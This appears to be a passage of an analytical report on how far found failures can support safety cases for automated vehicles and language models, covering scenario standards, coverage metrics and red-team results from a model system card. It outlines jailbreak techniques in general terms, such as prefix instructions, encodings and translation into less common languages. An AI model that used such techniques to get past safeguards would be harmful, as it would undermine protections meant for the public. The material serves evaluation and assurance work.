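# How far discovered failure cases can support a safety case for self-driving cars and language models

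## Safety cases, test scenarios and red teaming

Self-driving cars and large language models learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that engineers write by hand. Before release, developers search these systems for failures. Engineers put a driving system through thousands of simulated traffic situations, and testers try to get a language model to produce instructions for making a weapon. They repair the failures they find, and the developer then cites the testing and repairs as evidence that the system is safe enough to use. This leaves open what the developer can justifiably claim about the failures that nobody found.

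The answer matters in practice because the claim goes into a safety case, a document that other people rely on. In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems and built them around a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Several language model developers also refer to safety cases in their published safety policies.

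### What a safety case contains

A safety case sets out the reasoning and the evidence for believing that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Aviation, rail, defence and medicine have since adopted them.

Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, describe a safety case as claims about the system, evidence, and a rationale that connects the two. The developer starts from one broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until a piece of evidence can support each directly.

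*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) discusses a road-sign detector that first locates objects in a camera image and then labels each one. If it misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. The developer's broad claim might be that the car is acceptably safe on city streets in daylight. A narrower claim supporting it is that the detector recognises stop signs early enough for the car to brake. The evidence is a test in which the detector found the sign in, say, 9,990 of 10,000 images. This result supports the claim only if the argument explains why the images are representative of the streets on which the car will drive, and why the ten misses would not lead to a collision (perhaps because the camera captures each sign several more times as the car approaches).

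The argument is also the easiest part for developers to leave out. Feakins and colleagues point to a published template for AI safety cases in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. They object more broadly that safety cases for advanced AI tend to present a system as safe because its developer could not find problems at the time of release. In aerospace, by contrast, they say an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduce the chance of harm, and testing is only one of many steps. This criticism still allows testing as part of a safety case, but it implies that a search for failures is a weak foundation on its own.

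Wagner and Carlan note that the arguments in a safety case are usually inductive, so true premises give some grounds for the conclusion but don't prove it. To call a system "acceptably" safe, somebody must also set an acceptance criterion, the level of risk that the developer or the regulator agrees to tolerate, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour of driving. The safety case then has to show that the residual risk, the risk that remains after testing and repair, is below that level. Undiscovered failures are the part of the residual risk that the developer has not directly observed.

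### Why learned systems make the question hard

With conventional software, engineers write a specification and testers can check the program against each requirement. Safety cases were developed for products of this kind, and *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts the deterministic, specification-driven design of those products with that of current AI systems. Paterson and colleagues explain that in machine learning, representative data sets take the place of the detailed specification. Nobody has written down which arrangements of pixels make up a stop sign, for instance, so the closest thing to a definition is the training images, which are only examples.

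The number of possible inputs adds to the difficulty. A single frame of high-definition video holds more than six million values, and Paterson and colleagues conclude that a complete set of inputs for a camera on an open road is unattainable. Language models have a similar problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "open-ended domains" for settings with so many possible situations that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every use.

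Learned systems are not guaranteed to behave similarly on similar inputs, so a tester cannot try one input and draw conclusions about its neighbours. This makes a huge input space hard to test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists, among the minimum conditions for any safety evaluation, that good results extend beyond the prompts tested. It cites earlier work in which a model's safe behaviour did not carry over to prompts with the same meaning but a different structure.

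Even an identical prompt can give different results, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness there is. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, submitted 100 harmful prompts repeatedly and estimated the probability that a single try of each would succeed. As they raised the temperature, the average success rate stayed mostly flat until the highest settings, but the probabilities for individual prompts became far more varied. One refusal is therefore weak evidence about how a model will respond to that prompt again, and weaker evidence about how it will respond to similar prompts.

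### From the operational design domain to a single test

Engineers of self-driving cars narrow what a safety case must cover by specifying an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions, such as roads, weather, speeds and traffic, in which the system is designed to operate. The top claim in Wagner and Carlan's template is that the automated driver is safe enough within the ODD under consideration. A developer whose cars drive only on dry motorways needs no evidence about handling in snow, but does need evidence that the car will detect when snow begins to fall. A language model that answers the public has no boundary as sharp, since users can type whatever they like.

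An ODD is too large to test as a whole. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) treats it as a space of scenarios that engineers narrow down to individual tests. A scene is a snapshot of the surroundings and everyone in them. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) follows the standards in defining a scenario as the development from one scene to the next over time. A scenario category is a kind of traffic situation described in words, such as a cut-in, in which another car moves into the lane just ahead. *Towards an Ontology for Scenario Definition for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out that one category includes many scenarios and that one scenario can belong to several categories, so a cut-in during heavy rain may count under both "cut-in" and "rain".

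Engineers turn the category into a test by specifying it in more and more detail. The speeds in the table come from *Efficient falsification approach for autonomous vehicle validation* (2020); the situation and the pass criterion are illustrative.

| Step | What the engineer fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional scenario | A description in words | A car approaches a pedestrian who is crossing the road |
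| Logical scenario | A range for each parameter | Car at 50 to 100 km/h, pedestrian at 1 to 2 m/s |
| Concrete scenario | One value for each parameter | Car at 60 km/h, pedestrian at 1.1 m/s |
| Test case | A criterion for pass or fail | The car must stop without touching the pedestrian |

Most of the difficulty is in getting from the second row to the third. Speed varies continuously, and *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) notes that a single logical scenario can produce infinitely many concrete ones, depending on how finely the engineer divides the ranges. Steps of 10 km/h give a finite list, but one with no test at 64 km/h. The ranges alone also tell the engineer only which speeds are possible, not how often each occurs on real roads. Neurohr and colleagues mention that a logical scenario may include a probability distribution over its parameters, but this is optional.

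### Red teaming

Red teaming is a search, by people or programs, for inputs that make a system behave harmfully. The name comes from military and computer-security exercises in which one group plays the attacker. According to Bengio and colleagues, red teaming's main advantage over a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) is that testers can adapt to the specific system and design inputs to bring out its worst behaviour.

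Red teams testing language models usually target safeguards, which are measures that block harmful use, such as refusal training or input and output filters. A prompt that gets around the safeguards is a jailbreak. In the procedure Chouldechova and colleagues describe, the tester starts with a collection of harmful requests and transforms each one, for instance by adding an instruction to begin the answer with an agreeable phrase or by rewriting the request in a computer encoding. A judge, either a person or another program, then decides whether the system's response counts as a success for the attacker. The fraction of successes is the attack success rate. Red teams used to report mainly qualitative findings about how a system could be made to fail, but they now increasingly report this rate.

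The number depends heavily on the tester's choices. A stricter judge or a different collection of requests would change it, even though, as Kaur stresses, the model would be the same. Finding no failures is also limited as evidence. Bengio and colleagues state that when a red team identifies no risks, this does not mean the risks are low, because bugs often escape detection, particularly when the team has limited access or resources.

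Engineers who test self-driving cars run similar searches, though they more often call this falsification or finding critical scenarios. An algorithm varies the speeds, distances and manoeuvres of the surrounding traffic to find combinations in which the car under test crashes. In both fields, testers deliberately look for failures, so the share of tests that end in failure does not estimate how often the system will fail in ordinary use.

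### Failure cases and failure types

A failure case is one concrete input or situation in which a tester saw the system fail. A failure type is a group of failure cases that the tester treats as the same problem. Any estimate of what remains undiscovered depends on this distinction, because a thousand failure cases may all come from one defect.

*Dynasto* (2026), a study of automated search for driving failures, shows one way to group individual failure cases into types. Its procedure first removes near-duplicates, using a similarity threshold calibrated on about 100 hand-sorted scenarios. It then groups the remaining failures by features that are meaningful in traffic. The second step is necessary because two cut-ins with slightly different sideways positions can look like distinct events in the raw measurements. The same test campaign would yield a different number of types with a looser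 threshold or other features.

An apparent failure should count as evidence only after an audit shows that it is valid. For tests in simulators that generate traffic with a learned model, *WM-Cov* (2026) separates valid failures of the driving system from duplicates, impossible scenarios and simulator artifacts.

The same question arises for language models, where there is less to measure. Suppose a model refuses a request in English but complies when the request is written in Welsh, in Zulu or as a poem. One tester may record a single failure type, "unusual wording defeats the refusal", while another records three. Either count is reasonable, but the testers' estimates of how many failure types remain undiscovered will differ, so a safety case should state which counting rule the tester used.

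### Three meanings of coverage

Developers often cite a coverage figure as evidence that their testing was thorough. "Coverage" has at least three meanings, and the same testing can have high coverage in one sense and low coverage in another.

Catalogue coverage is the share of a list of situations or harm categories that the developer has tested. *Tagging Real-World Scenarios for the Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) recommends measuring the completeness of the set of categories separately from the completeness of the scenarios within each category, because categories are discrete and scenarios are continuous. A tester who runs one cut-in has covered that category but has learned little about most cut-ins. People also choose what goes on the list, and *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) concludes that current red teaming tends to reflect narrow slices of risk, those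 that are easy to measure, fit regulatory requirements or have caused public controversy.

Coverage can also mean the share of real-world probability that the tests represent. Each situation is then weighted by how often it occurs in real use, which engineers record in an operational profile. Fog on a mountain pass and dry weather on a motorway may each be one entry in a catalogue, but dry motorway driving may be a thousand times as common. A finite number of tests covers almost none of a continuous range, so the tester has to assume that each test's result also holds for nearby situations. For learned systems, that assumption needs evidence. A related quantity is the missing mass, the probability that the next draw from a given source belongs to a type not seen so far.

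Finally, some people use "coverage" to mean the amount of search effort, measured in runs, hours of expert time or rounds of attack. Effort is worth reporting, which is why *WM-Cov* gives its coverage results under a fixed testing budget. But a tester can put a great deal of effort into ten thousand variations on one jailbreak and leave most other attacks untried.

### A running example

An invented test campaign will serve as the example throughout. A tester has a catalogue with 50 cells. For a car, a cell might be a scenario category in a particular kind of weather; for a language model, it might be a harm category in a particular language. The tester performs 1,000 test runs, which fall in 45 of the 50 cells and produce 60 failures. The tester sorts these failures into 12 types, 4 of which occurred only once. The developer then repairs the system, and 1,000 new random runs produce no failures.

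The 45 cells measure coverage of the catalogue, and the 1,000 runs measure testing effort. None of the figures gives the share of real-world probability that the tests cover. Random sampling does not establish that share either, since a tester can sample at random from a source that looks nothing like real use.

Specialists would begin from different parts of this record. Automotive regulators and standards writers would start with the catalogue and want the developer to show that its scenarios represent the ODD. Language model developers would cite the 60 failures, and the safeguards they built in response, as grounds for release. Statisticians who estimate undiscovered failures would look at the 4 types that appeared only once, because a search that still finds new types has probably not found them all. Reliability engineers would calculate what failure rates the 1,000 clean runs can rule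 out. Researchers who study failed attacks would give the clean result weight only if the same tests would probably have exposed an unsafe system. Advocates of in-service monitoring, the collection and reporting of safety-relevant events after release, would treat all these figures as a provisional case that developers must keep checking against experience on the road or with users.

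## What automotive standards and regulations require of a scenario set

Automotive regulators and standards writers expect the developer to derive a set of scenarios from the operational design domain (ODD), test the car in them, and argue from the results that the car is safe throughout the domain. They largely agree on this method, but they leave the developer to propose how much coverage is enough.

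### Why an inventory can support a claim about the whole domain

The argument for this approach starts from the developer's freedom to choose the ODD. The developer of a shuttle on a fixed route, for instance, can survey every junction. Traffic in such a domain also consists of a limited number of elements combined in different ways. For example, an annex to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, pairs kinds of road users and objects with the things they may do: ten events for other vehicles (such as cutting in or braking ahead), three for pedestrians, six for cyclists, four for animals, and three for debris and other objects. Combining these 26 entries with, say, five road layouts and four kinds of weather gives 520 functional scenarios, few enough for a team of engineers to review one by one.

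The German research project VVM (2023) applied this reasoning to city traffic, building on an earlier scenario method called PEGASUS. Its framework combines an argument that the scenarios cover the ODD with processes for assuring safety. If that argument holds, good test results are some evidence of safety across the whole ODD.

An inventory also makes gaps visible. If nobody has tested a cyclist crossing at night, the inventory has an empty entry, but the same omission can be easy to miss in a log of a million kilometres. In *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, the guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) say the main contribution of the scenario approach is to keep whole types of scenario from dropping out of the risk analysis. They therefore want engineers to include every generated scenario in the analysis, even if they then label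 it implausible.

The list is finite only at a coarse level of description. DGITM (2025), the French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and mobility, recommends keeping "finite" lists at the level of functional scenarios, because broad descriptions help cover the space of possible scenarios. It also recommends looking beyond two-vehicle collisions to vulnerable road users and crowded situations.

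### ISO 21448 and the unknown hazardous scenarios

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken. For example, a camera that meets its specification may still fail to detect a white lorry against a bright sky. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from broken components, such as a failed chip.

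The standard divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the car handles them safely | Area 2: the developer must reduce the risk |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: harmless, but nobody has checked | Area 3: the developer must search for them |

The developer first describes the function and its ODD, then works out which vehicle behaviours could hurt someone, such as braking hard for no reason on a motorway. Next, the developer looks for functional insufficiencies, which are weaknesses in the specification or in a component's performance, and for triggering conditions, which are the features of a scenario that turn those weaknesses into hazardous behaviour. In the lorry example, the insufficiency is the camera's limited ability to separate bright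 surfaces, and the triggering condition is the bright sky. Ciuffo and colleagues add that a specification can be insufficient simply because its writers did not think of a scenario.

Once engineers know about a hazardous scenario, they can add a radar, make the car slow down in strong glare, or exclude the condition from the ODD. They then test the known scenarios again. If the remedy works, the scenario moves from the known hazardous area to the known harmless one.

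To find unknown hazardous scenarios, developers have to search for situations that the analysis missed. They drive on public roads, randomise simulations and combine unusual conditions. Once they find a hazardous scenario, it counts as known and goes through the same cycle of repair and retesting as the others. In the invented campaign with 50 cells, the 12 failure types became known when the testers found them, and repair should make them harmless. The count shows how many failure types the search has found, but not how many are still unknown.

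ISO 21448 therefore adds a quantitative argument. The developer derives a validation target from the acceptance criterion, a value that supports the claim that the car meets the criterion. If the criterion limits collisions caused by unnecessary braking, the target may be a number of hours of representative driving without such an event. For very rare harms, the required number of hours is very large.

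The four areas simplify practice, because engineers mostly know categories of scenario rather than individual scenarios. Every developer knows about cut-ins, for example, but few will have considered one by a van with a life-size photograph of a cyclist on its rear doors. A catalogue can therefore include every category while some hazardous scenarios within those categories remain unknown. Simulation has a similar limit. According to guidance from the University of York, it can show that a system reacts robustly to known triggering conditions, but is less suited to arguing resilience against unknown ones. Some tests with real vehicles, on tracks and on open roads, will always be necessary.

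### Standards on scenarios and machine learning

Several later standards fill in parts of this process. ISO 34502, also from 2022, describes a framework for scenario-based safety evaluation on motorways and other limited-access roads. It groups critical scenarios by whether they disturb perception (glare, or dirt on a sensor), the traffic situation that the car must judge (a sudden cut-in), or control of the vehicle (ice or a gust of wind). An automated car has to perceive, judge and act, and any disturbance must affect one of these steps, so the developer has a reason to think the list is complete. This reasoning is strongest for broad classes of disturbance, because engineers may still fail to think of every kind of glare.

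ISO 34505 covers how to turn scenarios into test cases. According to BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, its scope includes criteria for evaluating test cases (such as a scenario's frequency, criticality and complexity), coverage of requirements and of the operational domain, and ways to optimise a prioritised set of tests. The standard applies to systems at Level 3 and above, which do the driving themselves, although at Level 3 a person must take over on request. ISO/TS 5083 gives broader guidance on designing, testing and monitoring Level 3 and Level 4 systems, as BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems* explains.

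ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, addresses learned components. It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in production road vehicles, and it covers harm that arises when an AI component's output is inadequate or the component contains errors. Its main addition to a scenario set is attention to data. A developer may have a passing test in the cell for "child crossing at dusk" when the training images contain almost no children at dusk. The pass is then weak evidence that the system would pass with another child, so a safety case should discuss the data alongside the test.

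### The minimum scenarios in EU Regulation 2022/1426

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to them. The EU regulation binds manufacturers who want approval for a fully automated vehicle. It lists scenarios and requires manufacturers to go beyond the list.

The list includes lane changes, turning and crossing, emergency manoeuvres, entering and leaving a motorway, toll stations and automated valet parking. Manufacturers must use these scenarios wherever they are relevant to the ODD. The regulation also sets performance requirements for many of them. At speeds up to 60 km/h, for instance, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian who is in plain view and crosses at no more than 5 km/h. If an obstacle hides the pedestrian, the car must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.

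The rule for cut-ins is a formula. The car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision (TTC), at the moment the other vehicle enters the lane, is above

TTC = v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the speed difference in metres per second, β is the car's maximum deceleration, ρ is the time it needs to start braking and τ is the time it needs to reach full braking. For an ordinary fully automated car, the regulation uses β = 6 m/s², ρ = 0.1 seconds and τ = 0.3 seconds. If the car is 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) faster than the vehicle cutting in, the threshold is 16.7/12 + 0.1 + 0.15, or about 1.64 seconds. For a bus with standing passengers, which cannot brake as hard, it is 3.63 seconds. The duty applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

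This is a precise requirement on performance, but it does not determine how many cut-ins to test, or at which speeds.

Manufacturers must also generate scenarios beyond the list to cover "reasonably foreseeable critical situations" in the ODD, including technical failures and traffic hazards, and document their method. They can use expert knowledge to reason about what could go wrong, or extract situations from data on recorded driving and accidents. The European Commission also advises against limiting the parameters of critical scenarios to values found in databases. For example, a cyclist riding at 42 km/h can still be reasonably foreseeable when the fastest one recorded rode at 38 km/h.

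In March 2026 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added detailed tests for automated valet parking, as part of lifting the limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year for such systems. Parking suits a fixed list of tests about as well as any driving can, because the top speed is 30 km/h and the site is confined. Testers must place the smallest object the system has to detect in up to eight positions, including behind a curve, at the top of a downward ramp and in the middle of a parking space. The approval authority may still demand additional scenarios from the ODD, so the Commission evidently did not treat the list as complete.

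### The EU's acceptance criterion and "sufficient coverage"

For approval, the vehicle must pass the listed scenarios, and the manufacturer must also define acceptance criteria for the residual risk and show that the vehicle is free of "unreasonable risk". The regulation defines this term by comparison with manually driven vehicles in comparable services and situations. The automated vehicle must not increase the risk to its occupants or other road users, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. Being much safer than human drivers on motorways therefore does not make up for a higher risk at pedestrian crossings.

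A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, as an indicative overall level, but the manufacturer may use another metric or method. Ciuffo and colleagues stress that the figure is only one example of how to use accident data. It comes from aggregated EU data on buses, coaches, lorries and cars, so it does not reflect any particular route or vehicle. It also does not isolate the competent and careful drivers whose performance the manufacturer must take into account where data exist. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest that manufacturers may compensate with a stricter threshold.

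To connect the scenario set with such a figure, Ciuffo and colleagues describe a simulation method that tests many variations of each scenario and weights the results by how often the scenario occurs. In simplified form:

risk per hour = sum over all scenarios of (occurrences per hour × probability of a fatal outcome)

Suppose a car meets five cut-ins an hour and the simulated probability of a fatal collision is one in a billion for each. Cut-ins contribute 5 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, a twentieth of the indicative limit. An unlisted scenario adds nothing to the total, however dangerous it is. Ciuffo and colleagues accept that the result depends on a sufficiently complete description of the scenarios. They also warn that adding up residual risks can lead to wrong conclusions, since the relevant cases tend to occur in rare and unusual conditions.

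Their other two methods rely less on the list. A manufacturer can replay whole recorded trips with the current software, which covers situations no analyst thought of, but only those the test cars encountered. Or it can test on real roads and break a dangerous failure down into smaller ones that must happen together. If the camera misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the radar independently misses one in 10,000, both will miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million encounters. The calculation is wrong if one cause, such as heavy rain, degrades both sensors, so the safety case needs evidence that the sensors fail independently.

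The guidance repeatedly uses the phrase "sufficient coverage" but never gives a value for it. It recommends describing driving situations in layers, each with its own descriptors (road layout or weather, for example), and combining the descriptors to generate scenarios. When a new source such as an accident report contains a situation that the descriptors cannot express, engineers add a descriptor or widen the range of an existing one, then generate new combinations. But Ciuffo and colleagues state that they offer no method for turning this process into a concrete catalogue, and they leave the list of scenarios and descriptors to the manufacturer. The guidance is voluntary, and the European Commission (2025) has since extended it with addenda on safety management, remote operation, approval tests and the ODD.

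### What UN Regulation No. 185 requires of the safety case

On 24 June 2026, the forum hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted two parallel texts of international rules for driverless systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a separate agreement that also accommodates countries with other systems, such as the United States. Both require a safety case supported by virtual, track and real-world tests, as well as monitoring after release. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) sets out these requirements for the global regulation.

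The drafters deliberately relied less on fixed tests than earlier vehicle rules did. In March 2026, the drafting group's Japanese co-chair told the forum that the texts depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". The statement appears in the session report that accompanies UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the proposal for Regulation No. 185. The adopted regulation consists of that proposal with a set of late amendments (UNECE, 2026).

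Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the regulation's provisions on coverage. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in a strict interpretation, but the quoted paragraphs specify what the manufacturer must document and what the assessor must check.

| Paragraph | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 5.3.2.13 | The manufacturer describes how it identifies and generates scenarios, and shows that they cover normal driving, critical situations and system failures |
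| 7.3.2.14 | The manufacturer explains how it selects scenarios for reasonably foreseeable conditions and explores the range of parameters |
| 7.3.2.16(a) | Test plans explain how the selection gives "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", and state the method, metrics and targets |
| 8.3.1.4(g) | The evidence reasonably covers foreseeable conditions and events in the intended area, including conditions at and beyond the ODD's boundaries |
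| 8.3.2.1.2 | Virtual, track and real-world results together provide enough coverage to support the claims in the safety case |
| 8.3.2.4.1.5 | The assessor checks that the tests are suitable in their coverage, consistency and relevance |

An annex adds that coverage can refer both to the scenarios used in the tests and to the abilities the car demonstrates in them. The distinction matters when a scenario doesn't go as planned. For example, a tester may have another vehicle cut in front of the car to check its emergency braking, but the car may slow down so early that it never needs to brake hard. The scenario is then covered, but the car has not demonstrated emergency braking.

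The requirement to state metrics and targets is the most useful of these provisions for an assessor, who can challenge how a manufacturer measures coverage and what level it considers reasonable. In the invented campaign, the developer would have to explain why the catalogue has those 50 cells, what share of them it set out to test, and why five empty cells are acceptable. Reporting 1,000 runs would not satisfy the requirement.

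Foretellix makes two claims that go further than the quoted paragraphs. It calls the new regulation the first to require proof of ODD coverage for certification. However, the EU regulation has required authorities since 2022 to check that validation plans are robust, and it gives "reasonable coverage" of scenarios as an example. Foretellix also writes that under the new rules "miles driven is not evidence". Real-world testing is one of the new regulation's three sources of evidence, so a more cautious reading is that distance alone cannot establish coverage.

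Sources differ on when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would enter into force in about a month, while Foretellix gives January 2027 for Regulation No. 185. The later date fits the procedure for UN regulations of this type, which gives governments six months to object.

### The unfinished guidance on coverage

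Government and industry experts have been drafting a separate guidance document to interpret words such as "reasonable" and "sufficient" in the regulations. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) sets the regulatory text beside explanations and examples. The record of proposals for it shows how the drafters understood coverage in spring 2026.

The European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal dated 30 April, lists four items that an assessor can use to evaluate coverage: the operational environment, the car's behavioural competencies, the types of scenario, and compliance with the rules of the road. The assessor should also consider how these items depend on one another. According to a footnote, no single item can robustly document coverage.

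The dependence matters because tests can cover each item fully and still miss most combinations. Suppose the 50 cells of the running example are ten scenario types in five kinds of weather. A manufacturer tests all ten types in dry weather but only one, following another car, in the other four kinds. Coverage is then 100 per cent for both scenario types and weather, taken separately, but the manufacturer has filled only 14 of the 50 cells, or 28 per cent, and has never tested a pedestrian crossing in rain.

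A companion proposal from the European Commission covers tests of the fallback response, which is what the system does when it cannot continue normally, such as stopping safely or handing control to a person. The revised text removes references to numbers of users and to statistical methods for judging sample size. It encourages manufacturers to explain their choice of scenarios and justify the total number, and says that how diverse the scenarios need to be depends on the ODD and the use case.

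There is a reasonable case for this deletion, because a sample size that suits a motorway system may be far too small for a city taxi, and a statistical formula can look rigorous even when the sample does not represent real use. But the deletion also removes a prompt to state how much confidence the results justify. A manufacturer can explain convincingly why it chose 40 scenarios without establishing how often the fallback would fail in the next thousand.

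The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), another proposal, covers the confirmatory tests an assessor uses to check the safety case. The assessor may choose scenarios by considering the system description, the safety concept and the manufacturer's claims, and may test inside, at the edge of or outside the ODD. This is a sensible way to check the claims, but it is less likely to reveal a situation the manufacturer overlooked, because the assessor may start from the same description.

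None of this wording is final. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the working party reviewed a revised guidance document in September 2026 and sent it on for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027. If Regulation No. 185 takes effect in January, the first manufacturers may apply for approval before the forum has adopted any common guidance on coverage.

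Work on amendments has also begun. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks these negotiations, lists a British paper from September that identifies requirements in the regulation with no matching provision for assessment. In October, Japan proposed examining whether end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions, need their own requirements. Japan is concerned that outsiders can see little of how such a model reaches a decision and may struggle to reproduce its behaviour or find the cause of an accident. End-to-end systems would also complicate the analysis in ISO 21448, because the insufficiency behind a failure is harder to identify when there is no separate perception component to examine.

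### Why the rules set no numerical coverage threshold

The EU regulation comes closest to setting a coverage threshold. It allows authorities to assess test results by "setting minimum coverage thresholds for various metrics", but it gives no values and does not require authorities to set any. The Joint Research Centre's guidance gives no figure for sufficient coverage either. The coverage provisions of UN Regulation No. 185 that Foretellix quotes contain no numbers, and the targets come from the manufacturer's own plans. The law firm Sidley observed that the draft global regulation prescribes no single "bright-line performance metric". ISO 21448 leaves acceptance criteria and validation targets to the developer.

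EU law uses the 1.64-second figure for cut-ins to define what the car must be able to do, and 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour to describe a tolerable level of harm. A manufacturer could meet both in every test it ran and still have tested only a small part of the ODD.

A universal coverage percentage would be hard to defend, because coverage depends on how the manufacturer divides the domain. DGITM (2023) reproduces wording that defines catalogue coverage as "considered cases out of total cases", and the manufacturer largely decides what counts as a case. The invented campaign tested 45 of 50 cells, or 90 per cent. If the manufacturer merges each of the five empty cells with a tested neighbour, for instance by treating drizzle and heavy rain as one kind of weather, the catalogue has 45 cells and coverage rises to 100 per cent without any new tests. An assessor who sees only the percentage cannot detect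 this. The manufacturer therefore also has to justify the cell boundaries, with evidence that the car behaves alike in drizzle and heavy rain.

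## How red-team findings are used to justify releasing language models

Language model developers begin with a few dangers serious enough to affect a release, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. No regulation gives them a list of test scenarios like the one in the EU's rules for automated cars. A company's safety framework sets a threshold for each danger and ties it to safeguards required before release. The company tests the model against the thresholds, has red teams attack the safeguards, and fixes the flaws they find. It then publishes the results in a system card, a report that accompanies the model.

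### From a capability threshold to a release decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* all follow this logic. In June 2025, for example, as its models approached the "high" threshold for biology, OpenAI set out how it would strengthen safeguards, expand testing and work with outside experts.

Testers first measure what the model can do with its safeguards off, because an attacker who got past them would gain those abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, covers two versions of one model. Fable 5.1 is for the public, and Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for vetted users. In one test, the model had to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 221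 for its predecessor, Mythos 5.

Anthropic still places the model in the lower of its two tiers of cyber risk, partly because it has not seen the model develop novel attacks. But the scores were high enough that Anthropic decided to block potentially harmful offensive uses in the public version. The case for releasing Fable 5.1 to everyone therefore depends heavily on how well those blocks work, which the red teams tested.

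### What the red teams found in Claude Fable 5.1

Three outside organisations and Anthropic's own automated attacker tried to break the cyber safeguards. In this table, a universal jailbreak is one that works across many tasks, and a dual-use query is one with both harmful and legitimate uses.

| Tester | Search | Result | Not given with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | 11 candidate breaks across four tasks; no universal jailbreak | Number of tasks attempted |
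| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 automated and manual prompts | No output that an attacker could weaponise | Hours; number of tasks |
| Gray Swan, code | 24 scenarios | No working exploit | Attempts per scenario |
| Gray Swan, chat | 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries | Useful information for two dual-use queries | Attempts per query |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 calls to the model, eight runs per model | About as robust as Fable 5 | Number of tasks |

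These figures are much more informative than a statement that red teaming took place, but several can't be turned into rates. Eleven candidate breaks in four tasks would be a poor result if the testers tried five tasks and a better one if they tried fifty. The outside searches also come without a stopping rule, a decision made in advance about when to end the search. A reader can't tell whether Trajectory Labs stopped at 74 hours because its contract ended or because it had run out of ideas, and the second would be better evidence.

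Whether the 11 candidate breaks count as failures also depends on the definition of failure. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that its usage policy allowed all the requests. Seven of the sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers obtained one, but only with help from a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1, but it does not present this as a test result. The 74 hours of work therefore produced 11 failures by the testers' first count, four if a failure is a session that ended in a working exploit, and none if it is a breach of Anthropic's policy.

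Anthropic concludes that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". It devised its own severity scale because developers and governments had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. The scale considers how much ability the attacker gains, how many tasks the jailbreak works on, how little effort an attack then takes and how easily others can find the technique. A critical jailbreak would score high on all four, so the conclusion does not rule out serious jailbreaks that are less than critical. Anthropic says elsewhere in the card that breaking the safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

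A separate set of tests covered everyday harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, for a total of 112 combinations. These tests ran without the extra safeguards that protect the public version. The model gave a harmless response to 94.67 per cent of harmful requests when accessed directly, as software developers can do, without a system prompt (standing instructions that a product adds to each conversation). The figure was 99.53 per cent with the system prompt used on Anthropic's website. The published table gives margins of error but not the number of requests tested.

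An average over so many cells can hide a weak one. The figure for direct access was 1.67 percentage points below that of Claude Opus 5, another recent model, and most of the gap came from illegal substances. If all 16 areas had equal weight, the gap in that area would be more than 13 points.

### The evidence for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini

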